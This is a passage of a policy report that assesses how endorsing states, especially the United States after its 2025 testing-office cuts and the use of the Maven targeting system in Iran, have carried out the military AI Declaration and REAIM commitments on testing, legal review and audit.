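The Nairobi summit in April 2027 could still make commitments easier to check by introducing a short annual form. Each endorsing state might report the maximum failure rate it allows for systems that suggest targets, how many legal reviews it completed, how many systems it restricted or rejected as a result, and how many serious incidents it recorded. Governments could skew their answers, and outsiders could not fully verify them. But national totals reveal little about any one weapon, so a government would find it hard to justify withholding them on grounds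 of secrecy alone.

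## What endorsing states have put into practice

For endorsing states other than the United States, there is reasonable public evidence that rules exist, very little that officials apply them, and almost none that the rules came from the Declaration or REAIM. Outsiders cannot inspect test records, but governments publish policies and describe them to one another. If a defence ministry endorses the Declaration and later issues a directive that software like the vehicle-marking program must pass a test before soldiers use it, the directive shows that a rule exists. A test report on the program, or an order delaying it, would show that officials apply the rule. Neither would show that the ministry wrote the rule because of the Declaration, since it might have done so anyway as a member of NATO.

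### The 2024 plenary

The endorsing states held their first full meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. It drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, in person or online, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*. Those countries included 46 endorsers of the Declaration and 14 observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), so eight of the 54 endorsers did not attend.

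South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands briefed the others on how they were developing policies and practices to implement the Declaration's measures. These briefings are the closest thing to direct evidence that governments other than the United States acted on the text, but the policies were still in development and the university's account does not describe them. Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, saw an advantage in holding the discussions behind closed doors, since governments could talk to each other about their difficulties.

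Preparing for the meeting may have had some effect. A State Department official told Breaking Defense beforehand that endorsing governments had to work out whom to send and which agencies to involve. The official thought this was useful because it forced them to decide who was responsible for military AI. The result is modest, and the official had an interest in reporting it, but a ministry is unlikely to test AI well if nobody there is responsible for it.

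Much of the material came from the Pentagon. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of its online Responsible AI Toolkit, took the delegates through the toolkit and later reported very positive feedback from allies, though that doesn't show that any other ministry adopted it. Johnson also said that governments still lacked the tests, benchmarks and metrics to demonstrate that they were following the principles.

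Unintended bias came up repeatedly at the meeting. The university's account links it to the danger that a system might misidentify noncombatants, with deadly results, so bias is a matter for testing as well as ethics. The vehicle-marking software, for example, might mistake trucks common in one region for military vehicles, and testers would find this bias only if they had pictures of those trucks.

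### The working groups

The plenary set up three groups to work on implementation for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025.

| Working group | Led by | Measures of the Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H (well-defined uses), I (testing), J (safeguards) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E (appropriate care), F (audit), G (training) |
| Oversight | Austria, later joined by Germany | B (legal review), C (senior officials), D (bias) |

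American officials hoped that the plenary would become annual, with endorsing states taking turns to host it. Between plenaries, smaller groups would organise exchanges, workshops and wargames. Dividing the work made diplomatic sense because it gave several countries a stake in the process, but it made less technical sense because it put testing, audit and legal review in different groups although they depend on the same records.

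The oversight group at least started work. The UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) reproduces governments' submissions, including one from April 2025 in which Austria reported that it and Germany had been helping endorsing states share good practices and formulate policies. Austria did not name a policy that any state had changed as a result. At *Delivering Concrete Solutions*, a UN side event promoting the Declaration, the organisers similarly advertised activities more than results, listing expert exchanges, shared practices and capacity-building.

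### After Washington stepped back

The second plenary does not seem to have taken place. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published just before the A Coruña summit in February 2026, mentions one plenary and the creation of the working groups, and says the process stopped with the change of administration in 2025. In July 2026, Just Security again reported that the United States had suspended its efforts, despite considerable support for the Declaration from like-minded states.

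Suspending the work is different from withdrawing the endorsement. Washington does not appear to have made a formal statement on whether it still endorses the Declaration, and its silence does not establish that it has left or that it will keep following the commitments. Other endorsing states have not visibly changed their position.

In April 2025, almost three months after the new US administration took office, some endorsing states still wrote as though the process were continuing. In submissions that month, Germany described itself as actively engaged in implementing the Declaration, and Israel said it looked forward to joining future meetings. They may have expected the work to resume, or not have known that it had stopped.

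No other state appears to have taken over from the United States as convener. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* does not assign the United States that role, and all the endorsing states pledged to continue discussions. Austria, Canada, Germany and Portugal already led working groups and could have invited the others to a meeting. They apparently did not, which suggests that the joint work depended heavily on American staff and diplomatic effort. A more generous explanation is that these governments moved their effort to REAIM and the United Nations, which needed the same few officials.

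Testing probably suffered most. The United States led the assurance group with Bahrain, and Madeline Mortelmans, the Pentagon official who closed the plenary, had said the Americans had most to add on its technical subjects. Bahrain could hardly have replaced the American contribution. Other governments led the groups that covered legal review and audit.

REAIM is the obvious replacement. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that it could absorb some of the capacity-building previously done under the Declaration, and a Just Security article suggested that the A Coruña summit could fill the gap on operational questions. One of that summit's three themes was how to make AI systems explainable, traceable and testable. But REAIM brings officials together with companies, academics and campaigners, and a defence ministry may be reluctant to discuss a failed test in front of the product's supplier. Closed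 sessions for governments, which A Coruña also had, would partly solve this.

### What governments told the United Nations

The largest collection of national accounts is in the annex to the Secretary-General's report. The UN's disarmament office wrote to all member states on 12 February 2025 and printed the replies that arrived by 11 April. Thirty-one states replied. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024. They take the difference to mean that states are better able to address autonomous weapons, or at least have more developed positions on them.

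The actual number is slightly higher than thirty-one because UNODA publishes later replies separately, according to its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* page. Australia (2025), for example, sent its submission on 7 August.

The replies are imperfect evidence of what states do. The General Assembly had asked about opportunities and challenges for international peace and security, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. It did not ask how governments were implementing the Declaration or the REAIM texts, so a state that left out its testing rules may still have some. Governments also knew that other governments would read their replies, which gave them little reason to describe their own failures. The Secretary-General's summary covers states' domestic efforts in a single sentence. A direct survey might not have produced much more. When INEW (2025), a campaign coalition,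 surveyed states that had endorsed a similar declaration on explosive weapons, only just over a third answered.

The replies also came ten months before the Pathways, the most specific of the REAIM texts. They can therefore help show how states have applied the Declaration, the Call to Action and the Blueprint, but not the Pathways.

Of the first 23 replies in alphabetical order, from Argentina to Peru, ten name the Declaration and ten name REAIM or one of its documents. Only two, from Japan and Norway, name a published national policy devoted to AI in defence. Seven mention legal reviews, though some of these only summarise an international text. None of the 23 mentions a completed legal review of a particular AI system, gives an error rate, a number of trials or an example of a system that failed, or describes an audit.

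Six states that have endorsed at least one of the texts show how much the replies vary.

| State | National policy named | Testing | Legal review | Audit or tracing | Texts named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | None | Evaluation, classification and certification for defined use cases, repeated at intervals | Methods adapted to AI; new review after significant changes | Identifying and characterising errors | Neither |
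| Germany | None for defence alone; follows NATO's principles | Reliability and robustness throughout the life cycle | Not mentioned | Explainability and traceability | Declaration and REAIM |
| Israel | None | Not mentioned | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Not mentioned | Declaration |
| Japan | Basic Policy, July 2024 | Well-defined uses | Not mentioned | Transparency and accountability | Declaration and REAIM |
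| Netherlands | None | TEVV before deployment | Not mentioned | Traceability, as an example of a safeguard | Declaration and REAIM |
| Norway | Defence AI strategy, 2023 | Testing and verification within a defined scope, over the whole life cycle | Decision on whether a new weapon relying on AI would be lawful | Explainability and traceability | Neither |

A blank in this table means that a state endorsed commitments on testing, legal review and audit but did not mention one of them when it described its approach. The state may still have a rule on it.

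Israel was missing from the State Department's November 2023 list of endorsing states, but it told the United Nations in April 2025 that it had recently endorsed the Declaration. China, India and Russia never endorsed it. Israel's submission also lists practical measures that states should take, in wording very close to the Declaration's. The list includes appropriate steps such as legal reviews, oversight by senior officials and appropriate care by personnel, but it omits the measures on testing, well-defined uses, audit, training, bias and safeguards.

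Israel introduced these as "among" the measures states should take, so it did not reject the others, and its endorsement covers all ten. But it did not mention testing or well-defined uses, which are arguably the most important part of the Declaration for AI that helps to designate targets for lethal strikes. Breaking Defense names Israel's Gospel, alongside the American Project Maven, as an example of such AI.

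### Rules on testing

Norway has the clearest published rule of the six. Its *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in the Defence Sector* (2023) calls for each AI application to have an explicit and well-defined scope of use, and for testing and verification within that scope throughout the life cycle. Operators should also be able to identify unintended effects and take corrective action. These requirements are almost the same as measures H, I and J of the Declaration. Like measure I, Norway's account sets no acceptable error rate.

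France describes more of the procedure. Evaluators would analyse a system's risks during the design phase, classify it by how critical its functions are, and evaluate it at the matching level for defined use cases. They would repeat the checks at intervals that depend on the stakes. They would also record errors from testing and operations and use them to correct and retrain the system. This last step goes beyond measure I, which does not mention learning from mistakes made in the field.

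It is unclear whether France was describing its own practice, because it presented these steps as principles and measures for responsible AI and did not identify a directive that obliges French officials to follow them. France also named several AI tools its forces have, including one for training pilots, an offline translator and Oreille d'or, which processes huge amounts of acoustic data so operators can concentrate on the useful signals.

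If Oreille d'or wrongly discards a signal, the operator may never learn that the signal existed, so testers would have to measure how often this happens. The French submission does not include that figure, the tool's classification or the date of its last evaluation. France could at least have disclosed that evaluators had classified the tool, and at what level.

The Dutch submission is less specific, which is surprising given that the Netherlands started REAIM and had already briefed the plenary on its policies. It calls on states to use reliable TEVV to check that an application behaves as its designers intended and suits a specific use, so that they can find and fix problems before deployment. It presents this as a requirement for states in general and names no Dutch directive.

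Japan's defence ministry published its Basic Policy on promoting the use of AI in July 2024. It names seven fields for AI, including detecting and identifying targets, and makes human involvement essential. Japan's submission repeats measure H of the Declaration, on well-defined uses, nearly word for word, but does not repeat measure I, on testing.

Besides strategies and policy papers, some endorsing states have issued documents for the people who build and buy military AI systems. Britain has defence rules on dependable AI (JSP 936), and Japan issued guidelines for AI in defence equipment in 2025. Such documents are better evidence of a rule than a strategy is, because an official can follow or break them, but they are no better than a strategy as evidence that officials follow the rule.

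Germany's account is the weakest of the six on this point. According to the submission, the German armed forces set the highest legal standards for AI in weapon systems and apply NATO's principles throughout a system's life. Germany may well have strict procedures, but the submission gives no details that would let a reader check either claim.

Another United Nations report nevertheless finds that a growing number of states have adopted strategies in support of governing military AI over its whole life cycle. Horowitz and Kahn are more sceptical, and describe states as deploying the technology with a "patchwork of haphazard policies", if they have policies at all. Both accounts can be right, because a government can publish a strategy well before its officials have worked out how to apply it to a particular purchase.

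### Legal reviews

Legal review is the commitment states had most reason to be meeting already. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds more than 170 states, yet RSIS found that only a few countries have the capacity to review new weapons. An exact count would depend on voluntary disclosure, because Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or even report having a procedure.

Making weapon reviews compulsory did not make most states carry them out, which is a problem for treaty supporters. It is also a bad sign for the voluntary texts, since a state that has neglected a legal duty for decades may not respond to a request. If the main obstacle is a lack of lawyers and engineers who know how to review a weapon, workshops may help more than another legal duty. That is probably the best argument for the kind of joint work that the Declaration's oversight group was doing.

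In its submission, France says that states will have to adapt their review methods to military AI, and that lawyers should review a system again when an innovation or a new component may significantly change its effects. Connecting the vehicle-marking software to a drone's weapons would clearly require a new review. An update that improved its performance in snow might not, unless it also changed what the system did with its marks.

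Norway's strategy requires the state to determine whether international human rights law or other international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare that relies on AI. This partly provides what campaigners at the Geneva exchanges wanted, although it has the same limited scope as Article 36.

Indonesia, which had not endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025, also supports legal reviews. It wants states to carry them out at every stage from procurement to evaluation, which is more demanding than measure B of the Declaration.

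This evidence does not show that the Declaration or REAIM led to any additional reviews. Countries that already had a procedure in 2023 should not be credited with implementing measure B merely for keeping it. None of the 23 replies reports a new procedure in a country that had none, or an existing one that lawyers had extended from weapons to decision-support software, either of which would be better evidence.

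### Audit and traceability

When governments address audit, they tend to write about traceability, meaning that someone can reconstruct how a system produced its output. Norway wants AI applications to be sufficiently explainable, understandable, transparent and traceable. Germany supports similar principles through NATO, and the Netherlands suggests that international safeguards cover traceability.

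Traceability makes an audit possible, but it also requires an auditor with the authority to demand the records and the time to read them, preferably one who does not work for the office that bought the system. These three countries do not identify such an auditor in their replies. France has a standing Defence Ethics Committee that considers the ethical challenges of new technologies, but it is closer to an advisory body than to an auditor examining the logs of a particular system.

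Norway warns that increasing reliance on commercial systems can leave armed forces dependent on outside providers, with less control over updates and over weaknesses in proprietary products. For example, if a supplier can change the vehicle-marking software remotely, the army's records may describe a version that is no longer in use. Norway did not explain how its own contracts deal with this.

### Where the rules came from

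Similar wording in a NATO member's policy and the Declaration does not show that one led to the other, because the Declaration drew on principles that the alliance had already adopted. Lithuania, which joined the Declaration in November 2023, lists both NATO's six principles and the Declaration's measures in its submission, but does not distinguish what each has changed in its armed forces.

Norway's 2023 strategy contains close equivalents of the Declaration's main testing measures, yet Norway was not among the Declaration's endorsers that November. NATO's principles are the more likely source. This suggests that several other European NATO members would have similar rules today even if the United States had never launched the Declaration.

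India is a similar case outside NATO. It has endorsed neither the Call to Action nor the Declaration, but it is developing a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, based on reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness and privacy. Armies that plan to depend on AI have reasons to evaluate it whether or not their governments endorse either document.

The Declaration is more likely to have influenced Japan. Japan is not a NATO member, had endorsed the Declaration by early 2024, and issued its Basic Policy that July. Its submission borrows the Declaration's language and strongly supports both the Declaration and the REAIM outcomes. But when Japan explains how its defence ministry will reduce the risks of AI, it cites its own AI guidelines for business, published in April 2024. The ministry will also pay attention to international discussions, which presumably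 include those on the Declaration and at REAIM. The Declaration may therefore have shaped the policy to some extent, but the business guidelines are a more likely influence.

REAIM's influence on diplomacy is easier to document than its influence on armed forces. In June 2024 Chile and Costa Rica organised a regional workshop, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, for 12 Latin American and Caribbean countries. Four months later the defence ministers of the Americas met in Mendoza, Argentina, and recommended the ethical use of AI in defence and common standards based on consensus. The workshop may have contributed to these recommendations, but the conference was a separate process and neither Chile nor Argentina credits the workshop with them.

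The texts could make the most difference in countries that previously had no policy on military AI, because those countries have fewer other sources to copy from. El Salvador, which endorsed the Call to Action, wrote that Latin America and the Caribbean lag behind developed countries in technology and expertise, and that countries there need national positions before they can engage fully in the debate. Peru calls national strategies, standards and legal frameworks a priority, but its submission does not mention a Peruvian policy on military AI.

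Peru attended the Maryland plenary as an observer and endorsed the Declaration afterwards. The working groups then had less than a year before the United States stopped its efforts, so Peru cannot have received much of the help the Declaration was supposed to offer.

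## What the United States has done since writing the Declaration

The United States wrote the Declaration, and Congress pays auditors to examine how the armed forces test weapons. U.S. conduct is therefore the best available evidence of whether the commitments affect what a major military power does. Most of the rules behind the commitments are still in force. But since 2025 the Defense Department has cut back the office that checks its operational tests, listed testing among the obstacles to fielding AI, and used targeting software in war while declining to discuss how well it performs.

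### Where the commitments came from

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Declaration reused much of their wording. The "reliable" principle called for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life, which became measures H and I. The "traceable" principle supplied most of measure F, on audit. In June 2022 a responsible AI plan assigned particular offices to apply the principles. The United States therefore had to change very little at home to follow the Declaration.

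Measure C, on senior oversight, also had an American model. Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomy in weapons since 2012, and the Department of Defense revised it in January 2023, a few weeks before the department helped launch the Declaration. The department presented the directive's senior review as an extra step beyond the testing and reviews that any weapon needs. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The department's head of research joins them at the first stage and its head of acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

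It is hard to tell how much effect this review has. In 2023 Breaking Defense reported that no weapon was known to have needed it, which meant either that none had qualified or that officials had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) said the department had still disclosed little about how it applied the directive. The review covers only weapon systems, so it would probably not apply to software that suggests targets for an officer to approve, even if its suggestions lead to many strikes.

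### Testing guidance

The Department of Defense kept writing guidance on testing AI after the change of administration. Its manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems took effect in December 2024, followed by a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and one on autonomous systems that September. All three are far more detailed than anything in the Declaration. They give good instructions, but that is not enough to meet measure I, which requires more than instructions.

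Applying the instructions is harder. In January 2025, before any cuts, the Pentagon's test office reported that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and several other new technologies (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). The Department of Defense's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging.

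In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations on the department's policies for testing weapons in general. The GAO wanted testers to help plan purchases from the start, tests to be repeated as designs change, and soldiers to give feedback throughout. These steps would suit AI well because its makers update it often. The department agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to a letter from members of the Senate and House armed services committees that Senator Warren's office (2026) published.

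### The test office after 2025

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issued the December 2024 manual. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning rifles in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. The director approves test plans, judges whether the armed services' tests were adequate, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. This independence went beyond what the Declaration asks for.

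On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to the department's operational testing office in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons to the troops. The department expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

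GAO studied the results between January and June 2026, comparing staffing records from before and after the order and interviewing officials from the office and the deputy secretary's staff. An appendix to its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts, and the table adds totals.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
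| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give different figures for the office's size before the order. A defence official put it at 82 civilians in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and the congressional letter, citing GAO's briefing slides, gives 126 authorised posts. The figures may cover different things, such as filled and vacant posts. All the sources put the number left after the order at 30. The office has since regained 15 posts, ten of them in space and cyber.

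The number of programmes the office oversees fell by about a third, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of the drop reflects changes to how programmes are listed. The office reviewed the list against set criteria, such as cost and military importance, and merged some entries, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes, according to GAO. For about two months, they also lost access to the contractor-run database that holds the department's test data. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

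GAO also found that the changes had streamlined a few processes. Its audit examined the office's capacity and did not trace any faulty weapon to the cuts. The risk is probably greatest for equipment the department buys through its faster purchasing route for prototypes and quick fielding. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the office's list, and the law does not explicitly require the office to oversee them. GAO also reported concerns that the armed services might be using the route to avoid operational tests.

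Test results for the year were worse in some respects, but they are weak evidence of the cuts' effect. The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, about the same proportions as in the previous nine years. It found four of 11 systems operationally effective (36%), compared with 53% over those nine years, and three of 13 suitable for use in the field (23%), compared with 48%. If the true rates had not changed, results this low or lower would occur about 20% of the time for effectiveness and 6% for suitability, so the fall in suitability is less likely to be chance. But the fiscal year ended in September 2025, only four months after the cuts, and most of these systems were designed long before them.

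One reason the office gives for inadequate testing is that some systems reached the troops without prior operational testing, which bears directly on the commitments. In ten of its 28 evaluations, it did not have enough data from early tests to make a full judgment. The office also asks for more expertise in software integration and data analysis, which testers need to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems. It plans to study how the staff cuts have affected the department's testing expertise.

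Congress told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had not done so, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August complained that they had seen no analysis to justify the cuts, and that by 31 July the department had taken all the office's unclassified annual reports off its website. These reports were among the best public evidence any government had produced about its weapons testing.

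### Speed as policy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The governments at The Hague had also recognised the danger of adopting AI too early, but Hegseth gave priority to speed.

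The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department wants to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and will make this a primary criterion when it buys models. It will measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and will base future funding mostly on use and mission effects. Hegseth did not ask for a measure of error rates, though officials could count errors among the mission effects.

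Engineers can run thousands of automated trials on a new model in thirty days, which might be enough for a tool that summarises supply reports. Trials in which officers use the model under realistic pressure take much longer to arrange, and the department would need new ones each time it replaced the model. A state that skipped these trials after every update would struggle to justify calling its testing "rigorous".

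The strategy does less to weaken legal constraints. Hegseth wants AI contracts to permit any lawful use, which would leave the law as the limit on what the armed forces may do with a model. Legal reviews of weapons are not among the listed blockers. But American reviews rest on the department's own policy, and the board can waive policy. It isn't publicly clear what the board has waived.

The strategy requires programme managers to make suppliers provide documentation good enough for another company to connect its software without the original supplier's help. Hegseth's aim was to replace components quickly, but a defence official auditing a system could also use the documents to work out how it was built.

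The department has a case for haste. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argues that the department has historically used too little AI. Slow approval can also cause harm if the new system would have been safer or better than the old one. Critics reply that nobody can know whether a system is better without testing it, which seems right. A stronger argument for the department would be that field experiments are a form of testing, and the strategy does call for gathering operators' feedback "within days not years". That argument works for software that plans convoys, but with software that suggests targets, the people being bombed may be the first to discover a fault.

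On 5 June 2026, President Trump extended the approach to autonomous weapons in a memorandum ordering the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Senator Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the directive needs an update but not a rewrite. Whether the update weakens the directive can be judged only from the revised text.

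Congress, by contrast, has required the department to notify it within 30 days of any waiver of the directive, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA. The same provision extends an earlier act on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews. Senators Coons and Reed have also introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write requirements for reviewing and verifying military AI into permanent law.

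### Maven and the war with Iran

The largest test of American practice began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone footage. Maven now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons to use against them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven also used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike.

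American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. In remarks replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that about a thousand targets in the second Gulf War had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that in Iran one person had handled twice as many in two weeks. Even without sleep, that person would have had about ten minutes for each target. Sankar was praising a product, and other people presumably checked the targets later. But if his claim is even roughly right, it shows why tests of Maven need to include its users.

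On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. More than 100 were under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. According to a CNN report cited by Military Times, preliminary findings indicated that American officers had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. In late March the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role.

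If the former officials are right, the fault lay in the data, and better tests of the software's ability to recognise objects would not have saved the school. A check on the age of each target record might have caught the fault, and an audit of data sources under measure F should cover this kind of check. A finding of "human error" would not clear the system, because a platform that turns old records into strike options within minutes leaves people less time to notice that a record is old. Testers should measure how often people notice.

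Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old and incomplete. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The version used in Iran may be much better. The figures also do not separate missed targets from civilian objects wrongly marked as military. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The contents pages of the test office's annual report list no evaluation of Maven, though the office may have assessed it in classified work. The public does not know whether anyone tested the current version before the war, what error rates any tests found, or whether anyone tested the legal drafts.

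Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people using them might be unable to keep up. Witnesses similarly told Congress on 16 September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Performing as programmed is also a low standard, because it corresponds to verification but is little evidence of validation.

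There are also older doubts about Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi also finds that civilian harm increased in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and sees no evidence that the software reduced it. The increase is limited evidence against Maven, because harm also depends on how many strikes commanders order and under what rules, and the number of strikes that Maven aided is classified. The same secrecy prevents the department from showing that Maven spares civilians.

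Fewer people are now in a position to answer these questions. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that in February 2026 Hegseth cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works on reducing civilian harm, by about 90%. The casualty assessment team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. When such a team finds that a strike hit a school, testers can add the case to their data and look for others like it. Hegseth had also announced in February 2025 that the Army, Navy and Air Force would get new top lawyers. There is no public evidence that this changed the legal review of any AI system, but lawyers who expect to be fired for obstructing commanders have less reason to object to a system.

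In March 2026 the deputy secretary made Maven a permanent programme and pushed for the armed services to adopt it by September. All the combatant commands now use it, and the department is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The department could still meet measure H by defining and testing each new use separately, but adding uses to a single platform makes it easy to carry trust earned in one use over to another.

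### Kept, weakened or unknown

| Commitment | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (H and I) | Weakened | The guidance stands, but a much smaller office checks the tests and the strategy rewards speed |
| Legal review (B) | Cannot be judged | The department's review policy remains, but its reviews of AI systems are not public |
| Protecting civilians (B) | Weakened | Deep cuts to the staff who study civilian harm |
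| Senior oversight (C) | Cannot be judged | The public does not know how often officials use or waive the review, and the president has ordered a revision |
| Audit (F) | Cannot be judged | The department and Palantir hold the records |
| Publishing "appropriate information" | Weakened | The annual test reports came off the website |
| Continuing discussions | Not kept | The United States paused its work on the Declaration in 2025 |

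The conclusion on testing is the firmest because it rests on an audit with access to the records. Measure I never required an office like DOT&E, and most endorsing states probably have nothing comparable. Even after the cuts, the United States may test its weapons more thoroughly than many of them do. But it had rigorous testing and then removed most of the people who checked it, which is a move away from its promise to ensure such testing.

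Hegseth's 2025 order removed "non-statutory" functions, and his 2026 board can waive non-statutory requirements. Provisions that Congress had written into law were harder to remove, but the Declaration, a political promise, gave no protection. Hegseth's strategy does not mention the Declaration. Neither did the members of Congress who wrote to him in August 2026. They based their argument on American statutes, although they were complaining about the kind of testing the United States had promised the other endorsing states.

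Statutes have not worked perfectly either, since the members believe the department is breaking the one on unclassified reports, but they do give Congress something to enforce. Treaty supporters can cite this as evidence that binding rules last longer than promises. It supports national legislation at least as well, which a parliament can pass without waiting for other countries to agree.

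## Do the commitments cover general-purpose frontier models?

Many of the AI systems that armed forces now adopt began as civilian products. A general-purpose frontier model is a leading AI model, usually built by a private company, that can write, translate, program and plan for almost any customer. Anthropic's Claude, which the Maven targeting platform reportedly used in Iran, is one example. The commitments on testing, legal review and audit apply to such a model once an endorsing state's armed forces use it, but not to the company that trained it. The clauses on well-defined uses and audit suit these models so poorly that a state reading those clauses literally could hardly buy one.

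### Whom the texts address

The Declaration covers any AI that a defence organisation develops, deploys or uses. Its closing note on terminology defines artificial intelligence broadly, as machines doing work that would normally take a human mind, including predicting events and recommending what to do. A commercial chatbot fits that definition. But all ten measures begin with "States should", and AGORA accordingly classes the Declaration as applying mainly to government.

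In point 17 of REAIM's Call to Action, the governments at The Hague acknowledge that AI is developed mainly in the civil domain. Yet they ask companies only to "support and promote" responsible military use and to share good practices, with allowance for proprietary information. Point 10 applies more directly to the models themselves, because the governments want data protection and quality controls to cover training data. They do not specify whether the state or the company should set up those controls.

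In principle, REAIM's Pathways go further, because a company that trains models could accept their invitation on testing and audit trails for its own products. Their paragraphs about industry are much weaker. Governments plan to support joint research on making models more robust and easier to interpret, raise awareness of the REAIM principles among their companies, and invite companies to work on user interfaces. These paragraphs do not ask a developer to show its training data or test results to a ministry that buys the model.

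Governments seem to have had general-purpose models in mind in paragraph 11, where they acknowledge that AI advances may outpace assurance methods. They would have had little reason to expect narrow software, such as a program that marks armoured vehicles, to develop into artificial general intelligence.

### Four cases

| Case | Do the commitments apply? | Best contrary reading |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry uses an unmodified commercial model | Yes, once the armed forces use it | Measures F and H suit only systems that a state has built to order |
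| A ministry uses a version adapted for defence | Yes | They reach the adaptation but not the base model |
| A model has military potential but no military customer | No | The Blueprint has clauses on proliferation and misuse |
| An adversary uses a model | Only if the adversary has endorsed a text | The same Blueprint clauses |

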